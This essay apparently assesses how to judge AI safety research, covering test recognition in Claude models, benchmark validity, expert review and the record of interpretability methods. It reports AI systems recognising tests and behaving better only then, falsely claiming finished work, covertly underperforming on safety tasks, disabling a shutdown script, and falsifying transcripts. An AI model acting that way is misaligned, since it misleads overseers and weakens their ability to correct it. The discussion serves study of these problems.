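In the worst case, suppression reversed most of Sonnet 4.5's apparent improvement of 11 percentage points. On a second test, about sabotaging research, it raised misbehaviour by only a few points, although Sonnet 4 had misbehaved over 40% of the time. On a third, about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved in other ways, which seems a fair reading.

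Recognising a test might improve a model's behaviour simply by reminding it of its ethical principles, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. This makes little difference to an evaluator, because a model that gets the reminder only in tests will still behave worse outside them. Suppression is also imprecise and may have damaged the model's reasoning, so 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

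Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its recognising that it was being tested, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic withheld the full results of similar tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions significantly more often than earlier models did that it is being tested, though so far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

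### Training on cases like the test

Sonnet 4.5's scores had another weakness. Anthropic explained the following year that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models it had trained on situations built like its honeypots. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined what such training does.

Researchers tested Sonnet 4 in scenarios designed to tempt it into blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

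The project looks like a near-complete success if judged by that score alone. But Anthropic also ran automated audits covering a wider range of situations, and found that the training had not reduced misbehaviour in them. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The result is a clear case of Campbell's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it.

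They also trained the model on text much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The honeypot score improved just as much with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and this time the model also did better on the audits. An evaluator who saw only the honeypot scores could not have told which method had made the model more trustworthy in general.

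These experiments are stronger evidence about a method than comparing last year's model with this year's, because the researchers applied each kind of training to the same starting model. However, the audits were an older version of Anthropic's own, so they do not show how the model would behave in every situation.

### Checks an evaluator can run

The simplest safeguard is a held-out test, one that the team neither trains on nor uses to choose between methods. This test should put the model in a different kind of situation, because new questions of the same type are not enough. Anthropic's training situations were not copies of its honeypots, and the scores were still misleading. Ideally, somebody outside the team should write the test. Once it is published, its usefulness is limited because later models may be trained on text about it. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training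 came before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

An evaluator should also compare models of similar capability. The best comparison is the same model with and without the new method, as in *Teaching Claude Why*. If that is impossible, an evaluator can compare models from different developers. For example, Mistral Large answered 44% of GPQA's questions correctly and Amazon's Nova Pro answered 47%, according to their providers. But when Wang and colleagues ran AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, Mistral Large scored 0.24 out of 1 for safety and Nova Pro scored 0.75. General knowledge can hardly explain a gap that large. It probably comes from something the developers did differently, though the comparison does not identify what that was or whose research it came from. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which makes incompetent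 models look safer than they are and is another reason to compare models of similar capability.

Models' scores on a safety test are worth comparing with the score of a deliberately useless program. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell dangerous records of agent behaviour from harmless ones, and about 53% of its records are dangerous. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of dangerous records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 and outperform five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

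Finally, independent measures should agree. Two multiple-choice tests may agree only because they share a format, so the measures need to differ in method as well as in wording. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* offers a way to separate the effect of a test's format from the effect of the property it is meant to measure.

This 2026 study scores the questions from each of five benchmarks of harmful behaviour using all five scoring methods, so a researcher can see whether a result depends on the questions or the scoring.

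Measuring agreement between tests also requires a reasonable number of models. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Their strongest result was a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, after adjusting for capability. This is decent evidence that both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, but it isn't evidence about blackmail or sabotage.

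Tests that a model can recognise as tests may give consistent results that are all wrong in the same direction. At least one measure should therefore come from ordinary use, such as a review of what a developer's agents did on real tasks in the months after release.

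## Can experts tell which safety research is good?

Funders choosing between proposals can't compare test scores, because nothing has been built to test yet. They have little evidence except the plans and the applicants' past work, so they ask experts in the field. They often have to ask again when the project ends, because nobody can yet tell whether the results made AI safer.

Expert ratings can mislead a funder in several ways. Reviewers may disagree, so that the decision depends on who read the proposal. Even when they agree, their ratings may be poor predictors of how the research turns out. And reviewers who are usually right may all be wrong about one kind of research, because they learned the same assumptions from the same people.

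### Do reviewers agree?

Some of the best evidence in AI safety comes from *TASTE*, a study of whether AI models can judge research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) needed experts' verdicts to compare with the models' answers, so they recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments, starting from the questions behind real proposals. Four of the researchers, in two pairs, scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it with their partner. The study then measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

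| Judgements compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs of proposals in the final benchmark | 77% (estimate) |

Chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Discussion made no difference overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when researchers had discussed the proposals and felt very confident, which happened in under a fifth of the comparisons. Even the rise from 59% to 68% could be luck, since it is based on about 70 comparisons at each stage.

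The benchmark's figure is higher because Baig and colleagues kept only the easy pairs, in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Funders mostly need help with proposals near the cutoff, and 53% is probably the better guide for those.

Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. A language model attributed about 37% of the disagreements to mundane causes, such as a misread proposal, confusing text or earlier work that one researcher didn't know about. It attributed another 23% to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% to different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the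 researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. More time would help with the misreadings, but time alone would do much less about the other two causes.

Medical research has the same problem. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. On average, two ratings of the same application were no closer than two ratings of different applications. However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25, some after revision. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers can't rank good applications consistently, but it provides little evidence on whether they can tell good ones from bad.

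One person's standard can also drift. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight reports from a three-day AI safety event, seven of them in one long evening. A script showed that Schipper's standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. Giving each reviewer the proposals in a different random order is an easy precaution, because it prevents any one applicant from benefiting by being read last every time.

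### Do ratings predict results?

The largest studies of this question also use NIH data. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with peer-review scores one standard deviation worse had about 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. This held after adjusting for the applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution, so the reviewers had apparently seen something in the proposals that was not on the CVs.

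Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They looked only at the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%, because the NIH had become so selective that it was mostly choosing among applications of that standard. Within this range, the scores poorly predicted how productive a grant would be.

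Both results can be right. With 130,000 grants, even a weak trend shows up clearly in the averages, but an official choosing between two applications can't average out the variation between individual grants. The trend also weakens within a narrower range of scores, because the applicants differ less, even though the reviewers are no worse at their job. Suppose scores and later results both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.30 across all applicants. The higher-scoring of two random applicants will then do better about 60% of the time. Among the top fifth of applicants, the correlation falls to about 0.15 and the higher scorer does better only about 55% of the time.

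A funder can therefore use scores to reject weak proposals and still have no good reason to prefer the tenth-ranked proposal to the fifteenth.

In AI safety, the most detailed data come from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people with mentors in each cohort. MATS (2026) compared information from fellows' applications with the evaluations their mentors later gave them. The application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in evaluations in three successive cohorts. MATS summarises this as "at most ~25%", although two of the three figures are higher. If 25% is about right, the correlation is 0.5, and of any two fellows, the one with the stronger application would get the better evaluation about two times in three. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that the central reviewers' scores alone explained 18% of the variance in the latest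 of these cohorts, though for only 59 fellows.

In three cohorts, scores on CodeSignal, a coding test that MATS used, predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. If the test kept out people who couldn't program, the fellows would differ less in coding ability than the full pool of applicants, just as the top fifth of NIH applications differ less in quality than the full pool. Fellows who got in despite a low score probably had some other strength, which would also make the test look less useful than it is. MATS could check by admitting a few applicants without looking at their coding scores.

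The evaluations are only opinions. Mentors rate fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a single factor explains 60–70% of the variation in all four. Mentors probably form a general impression of each fellow and let it influence every rating (a halo effect), though it may be that good fellows are good at everything. Many mentors also helped choose the fellows they later rated, and may be slow to conclude that they chose badly.

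The evaluations also can't easily show whether selection has improved. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts while MATS changed its methods. In the last of these cohorts, 40% of fellows scored at least 8, up from 22–33% in the earlier ones. That might be a real improvement, but if mentors compare each fellow with others they have known, the averages will be similar however good the cohort is.

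An expert's ratings of individual people can also change a good deal while the average rating stays the same. Suppose a senior researcher rates 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale, then rates them again a year later. The mean change might be zero, so the early ratings were neither too generous nor too harsh overall, but the changes might have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, nearly half the ratings would have changed by more than a point and about 15% by more than two.

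Whether that is a lot depends on how widely the ratings are spread. If the early and later ratings both have a standard deviation of 2 points, their correlation is about 0.75. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the correlation is only about 0.02, and the early ratings are useless for telling people apart. Even a high correlation would show only that the researcher was consistent, since the same person gave both ratings and might have remembered the early ones.

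### Citations are opinions too

Like ratings, citation counts depend on expert judgement. They are in effect a large, informal poll of which papers researchers thought were worth mentioning. This poll has some advantages over a review panel, because many more people take part and they have seen the results. But a citation that criticises a paper counts as much as one that builds on it, and papers in crowded or fashionable areas collect more citations.

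This also limits Li and Agha's citation result, which shows that one group of experts could partly predict what other experts would later find worth citing. If both groups overlooked the same important work, the correlation would be just as strong. Patents are a more independent check, but they are of little use for AI safety, where a method does the most good if every developer can use it freely.

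Much AI safety research appears on forums and company blogs, where citation databases often miss it. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), for example, appeared on the forum LessWrong, so a database that covers only journals and conferences would omit it. The study used the rate at which papers gain citations as a measure of quality, though Mahajan and colleagues suspected that the measure was flawed. A developer can also adopt a safety technique without citing anyone. Citations take time too, since work must first be published, and only 14% of the fellows in a recent MATS cohort had published anything after about six months.

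An evaluator can still learn something from citations by comparing papers of the same age on the same topic and by reading the work that cites them. Twenty citations from teams that used a method are better evidence of its value than two hundred from papers that only list it as related work.

### When the experts share a mistake

Asking more reviewers helps if their errors are independent. If each reviewer's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n ratings has an error variance of:

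σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If reviewers' errors are independent (ρ = 0), four reviewers cut the typical error in half. If ρ = 0.3, even a hundred reviewers cut it only to about 55% of its original size, because adding reviewers doesn't remove the error they all share.

High agreement among experts doesn't rule out an error they all share, and may even result from one. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and a panel of them would have agreed about which aether experiments to fund. Physicists could test the idea, and the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 helped to discredit it, but AI safety researchers can't run an equivalent test on a dangerous future system.

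The experts who judge safety research belong to a small community. MATS found that a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference. Fellows with such a reference later got slightly better evaluations, averaging 7.65 against 7.31 for other fellows. But the mentors who wrote those evaluations mostly work in the same field as the referees, so the result cannot show whether people outside the field would have chosen better fellows.

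Safety researchers openly disagree on some large questions, such as whether developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was good for safety. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Its developers saw it as a step towards aligning more powerful systems, and it became a standard part of turning a language model into a chatbot. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, argued that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could make progress on harder problems, and that RLHF had not sped up AI development by much. Critics reply that it made chatbots good enough to sell, which brought in money and competition. They add that it rewards answers that look right to people, so it may hide a model's faults without removing them.

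The two sides can agree that the experiments were excellent and still disagree about whether the research did more good than harm. Much depends on how soon companies would have found a similar method anyway, and on whether faster progress left less time for safety work. Rating the quality of papers will not settle either point. The *TASTE* study scored proposals from 1 (the typical output of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). A proposal could earn a 5 even if carrying it out would make AI more dangerous.

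A funder that asks reviewers about effects should therefore allow negative ratings and look at more than the average. If three reviewers rate a research agenda at +4 and three at −4, the average is zero, the same as if all six expected it to have no effect. But when reviewers disagree this much, some of them must be badly wrong, and it would be worth finding out which.

Baig and colleagues suggest asking researchers only about their own narrow areas, which would probably reduce misreadings and raise agreement. It could also exclude sceptics, since people who think a line of work is harmful seldom become specialists in it. Specialists are the right reviewers for a single experiment, but a decision about the whole agenda also requires people who chose to work on something else.

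### Judging research done by AI

AI systems now do some of this research and could in principle review it too, but the *TASTE* results are not encouraging. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and nearly all the others' scores were within the range expected by chance. Models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its starting question, although their instructions told them not to. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, as Baig and colleagues note, so general ability doesn't guarantee agreement with experts.

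The comparison with humans is not quite fair, because the experts had discussed the proposals with a partner and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted in the online discussion that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with the experts.

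Models do much better when an experiment produces a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing power they needed to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best human attempt, although the margin of error runs from a slight advantage for the model to a more than fourfold one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, such as sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A funder can check results like these without asking anyone's opinion, though the usual doubts about benchmarks apply.

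*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from UK AISI, argues that AI-produced safety research could contain serious errors that reviewers miss, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive them. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Models also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an AI doing safety research might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later AI systems may also offer arguments that no human can follow.

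Shared errors are a particular worry here. A thousand studies by copies of one model may all depend on the same misjudgement, so they could provide little more evidence than a handful. A related model reviewing them may have the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues point out that counting overlapping evidence as independent could make the overall conclusion far too confident, even if no single study contained a mistake.

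Bowkis and colleagues are mostly concerned with future systems, and they accept that many of today's errors are easy to catch. But some current models already misreport their own work. GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of cases. Bowkis and colleagues also set aside deliberate sabotage, which is no longer hypothetical. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a model that secretly did worse on safety work.

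A funder can at least measure how well its reviewers catch such errors. It could have someone insert serious mistakes into half of a set of sound AI-written studies, then count how many the reviewers find in the time they normally spend. If they miss most of the mistakes, their approval of other AI-written studies is weak evidence that those studies are sound. If they catch nearly all of them, that is some reassurance, though a person will tend to insert the kinds of mistakes people make, which may differ from those an AI makes.

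## What does the record of interpretability research show about judging an agenda?

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is one of the few AI safety agendas old enough for an evaluator to compare its early promises with its results. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the steps of a neural network's computation. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). They hoped it would help to explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built. A good enough account of a model's internal workings might expose deception even if the model gave good answers in every test.

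In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put a date on this promise. He set the company the goal that by 2027, interpretability should reliably detect most problems with a model. Each part of that goal is hard to check. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Nobody knows how many problems a model has unless researchers planted them, so nobody can otherwise say whether a method has found most of them. "Reliably" needs a limit on false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a real problem, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 95 with real problems and 999 harmless ones.

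### Sparse autoencoders and how researchers scored them

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. Early researchers hoped that each number, or neuron, would stand for one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated ones. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

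A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary, which it learns from examples:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, b is a constant and d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary entries, called latents. The numbers f₁ to fₘ give the strength of each latent, and nearly all are zero for any one activation. Ideally, each latent stands for a concept that a person can name, such as French text or a request for something illegal.

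Researchers ranked SAEs on two measures, reconstruction error and sparsity. Reconstruction error is the gap between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Researchers can measure it directly, or put the rebuilt activation back into the model and see how much worse the model predicts the next word. Sparsity is how few latents the SAE uses at a time. An SAE can nearly always reduce its error by using more latents, so a new design counted as progress if it had a lower error at the same sparsity.

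Neither measure shows whether an SAE has found the concepts that the model uses, and nobody has a list of those concepts to check against. An error of zero was never realistic, and a fall from 20% to 15% is hard to interpret because the missing 15% could be noise or could include the sign of deception that a safety team is looking for. It was probably not all noise, because larger SAEs found concepts that smaller ones had missed.

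Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its leader, Neel Nanda, later admitted he had learned little in the first half of that year. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said things improved when the team stopped asking how well SAEs decomposed a model and started asking what people could do with them.

### The comparison with simple probes

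The team chose a task that is useful in its own right, detecting harmful user requests. It expected SAEs to have an advantage because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of its training examples, and so should work better on unfamiliar requests.

The competing method was a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors. A probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. It learns the weights from labelled examples and has no dictionary of concepts.

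In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for a word count. The hardest test used 3,850 requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless framings of harmful text that were not in the training data.

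| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 SAE latents | Good on familiar requests, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| SAE latents, after further training of the SAE on chats | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the activations as rebuilt by the SAE | Significantly worse on unfamiliar requests than a probe on the originals |

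The last row suggests that the SAE was throwing away information the task needed. A year of reconstruction scores had not shown this.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team had used SAEs to discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as how often they ended with a bracket, and had then removed those differences. Otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on them and done worse. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could spot such flaws in a dataset about as well as SAEs.

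One concept in one small model isn't much evidence, and Smith and colleagues said they would not have changed direction because of it alone. But other groups had found poor results when they used SAEs to make a model forget something or to steer its behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes under difficult conditions and found that adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how they were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. They had wanted SAEs to perform better, which makes the result more believable. It isn't fully independent of DeepMind's, though, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies.

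In March 2025 DeepMind's team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it did not abandon them, and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. Nanda says SAEs are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but simpler methods work better when they do. Anthropic's interpretability team still called SAEs "a valuable tool" in its June *Circuits Updates* (2026).

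### DeepMind's rule for proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, turned this experience into a rule. Researchers should first choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. They should then find a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. If success on the proxy task wouldn't make them believe they had moved closer to the goal, they need a different task.

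Lower reconstruction error fails this check, because the team could have kept lowering it for years without learning whether SAEs would help anyone catch a dangerous model. Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar jailbreaks passes the check, at least for the goal of monitoring models.

The rule leaves room for less practical work. A proxy task can be a prediction, such as "if we remove this part of the model, it will stop refusing requests". The team also lets researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task that would confirm their findings.

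Proxy tasks can still mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on such a task and miss every competent liar. In a better-designed exercise, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. But those researchers could search the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions were close to a clever text search. DeepMind's team admired the work but doubted that the same methods would succeed on a real case.

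A test on a proxy task should also compare the interpretability method with the simplest alternative. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals. If an SAE had led them to the same explanation, an evaluator might have counted that as a success for SAEs, although reading the reasoning would have been enough.

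DeepMind's researchers praise Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic as unusually successful. Lindsey is more cautious about proxy tasks, finding them useful for checking a result at the end but not much help during the research. An evaluator can accept this, because the final check is the one a funder needs to see.

### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it has moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun to study models at other levels of abstraction, instead of only breaking them down into components.

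One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team also had more urgent work. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why.

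These reasons limit what readers can conclude about the old agenda from the announcement. A team may put aside promising long-term work to deal with an emergency, so where researchers spend their time is weaker evidence about an agenda than a test like DeepMind's.

As written reasoning becomes less informative, Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly. But tools that translate this activity into ordinary text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Amodei's goal is therefore almost certainly unmet as 2027 approaches, though Anthropic would have another year if the date were read generously.

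Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the best-documented of these tools, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error, so in theory NLAs have the same weakness as SAEs. A description could help the second copy rebuild the activation and still mislead people.

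This time the researchers also tested their method on a task. They gave NLAs to AI agents investigating what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents with other tools. Some succeeded without access to the model's training data, so they could not have relied on the text search that weakened the earlier exercise. Anthropic also used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. These results are much better evidence than any reconstruction score, although they all come from the company that built the tool.

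### Did the agenda fail?

The agenda has not met the standard of 2021, because nobody can turn a leading model into something like readable source code. DeepMind's team lists several obstacles. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers remove part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the removed part did. Modern models also reason at length and use software tools many times, while most interpretability methods examine a single step.

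Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had been sceptical for years. In a comment on DeepMind's announcement, he said his doubts were why he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the agenda's long dominance on a culture of "genius worship". In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that systems as complex as large neural networks may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather study broad patterns across the whole network than try to explain it from its smallest parts.

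That argument looks good in hindsight. Anthropic checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well only because it recognised tests, which is probably the best-known use of interpretability on a released model. The method that worked best in that check was based on comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, which is close to what Hendrycks recommends. SAEs did no better, despite all the effort that had gone into them. Still, leaving a topic off a list is not a dated prediction, and being right once doesn't show that a sceptic would be right about other agendas.

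A failure of adoption is harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that METR's 91-page report never uses the word "interpretability". The investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts, even though the agents had looked into how to falsify them and had altered parts of roughly 7% of those METR examined. But the investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, so nobody could test whether interpretability methods would have worked on it. At Anthropic, by contrast, Lindsey's team has worked on several investigations of this kind.

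### Useful partial results

The case for partial success rests mostly on probes, steering and the newer translation tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that an internal signal accompanies cheating and that probes can detect it with little compute while a model works. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in 2025 that probes were a "really simple, really boring technique" that worked. DeepMind's team also credits the field with discovering that models plan ahead and that they represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

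This record supports interpretability in the broad sense, but gives much less support to the ambitious agenda. Linear probes are older than SAEs and don't depend on them, so their success does little to justify the money spent on SAEs. DeepMind's team makes a stronger argument, that the ambitious work trained people who then knew how to use a model's internals when a practical problem came up. This is plausible, but no one has compared these researchers with similar people who spent the same years on something else.

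AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood". A probe that detects cheating today may also fail once models learn to evade it. Henry cites an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training.

### Dropped too early?

Leo Gao, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, replied to DeepMind within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that researchers are still finding simpler and more faithful accounts of how networks compute, and that real understanding makes it much easier to see what has gone wrong in a model. One commenter answered that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Finding faults might take much less than full understanding,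 so the two may partly be arguing about different goals.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how pragmatists judge research. It argues that work on a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and that if researchers must always compare it with less demanding methods that ignore the internals, the projects that survive will be those that outperform these methods, whether or not they explain anything. It also argues that NLAs fail as explanations, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given phrase and the output can describe thoughts the model never had. This is a fair warning about NLAs, and it is close to Richard Ngo's objection to planning research around its uses. It is less convincing as a defence of SAEs, because researchers had promoted SAEs partly as a way to find and control concepts, and other methods did that better.

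New evidence also suggests that the original problem may be easier than researchers thought. Goodfire's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Henry discusses, claims that most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters can now be understood. If that holds up, many neurons were readable all along, and SAEs partly addressed a problem that researchers had overestimated. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata. But Goodfire calls its audits preliminary, and its example from a model with trillions of parameters is a "hand-picked slice". Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still have to work out how billions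 of them together produce a lie.

The field is also still pursuing ambitious work. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100–200 full-time researchers work on that agenda. DeepMind's team itself wants it to remain "one bet among several".

On present evidence, "useful partial results" best describes interpretability as a whole, and DeepMind was right to cut back on SAEs. Nobody knows yet whether anyone can eventually understand a whole network. The SAE results provide little evidence on that question, because a different method might succeed where SAEs did not.

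### What an evaluator could have asked for in 2022

An evaluator in 2022 could not have named SAEs, which became prominent only after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. But tests that apply to any method were possible, since linear probes already existed and researchers already knew how to plant hidden faults in models. The evaluator could have separated three claims that supporters often made together:

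| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It can detect a known danger | Train the new method and a linear probe on the same examples, then try both on unfamiliar cases | The probe does as well |
| It can find an unknown danger | One team studies the internals of models with planted faults, while another sees only what the models write; neither sees the training data | The second team finds as many faults |
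| It explains how a model works | Use the explanation to predict what the model will do after a specific internal change | Someone who has only read the model's past answers predicts as well |

The first test would have settled the most. DeepMind's version needed only a few thousand examples and a small open model, so someone could have run it on SAEs in early 2024, about a year before the team published its results. A single defeat would not have persuaded supporters, and probably shouldn't have, so the evaluator should have chosen several tasks in advance and asked supporters how many of those tasks SAEs had to win. Letting supporters pick some of the tasks would have made a bad result harder to dismiss.

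The second test would have prevented too harsh a verdict on SAEs, because they turned out to be good at discovery. The third would have been fairest to people who want understanding for its own sake. Supporters could have said how large a network they expected to explain each year, and a funder could then have seen whether they were falling behind. Falling behind would not have shown that full understanding is impossible, since a method that fails in 2025 might succeed in 2035.

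Interpretability later proved most valuable for suppressing models' recognition that they were being tested. No evaluation of interpretability methods in 2022 could have covered this use, because models at that time hardly ever showed signs of recognising a test. A funder who had stopped paying for all interpretability work when SAEs lost to probes might have lost the people who later did this work. The comparisons with probes would have been a good reason to move those researchers off SAEs, but not to stop funding them.

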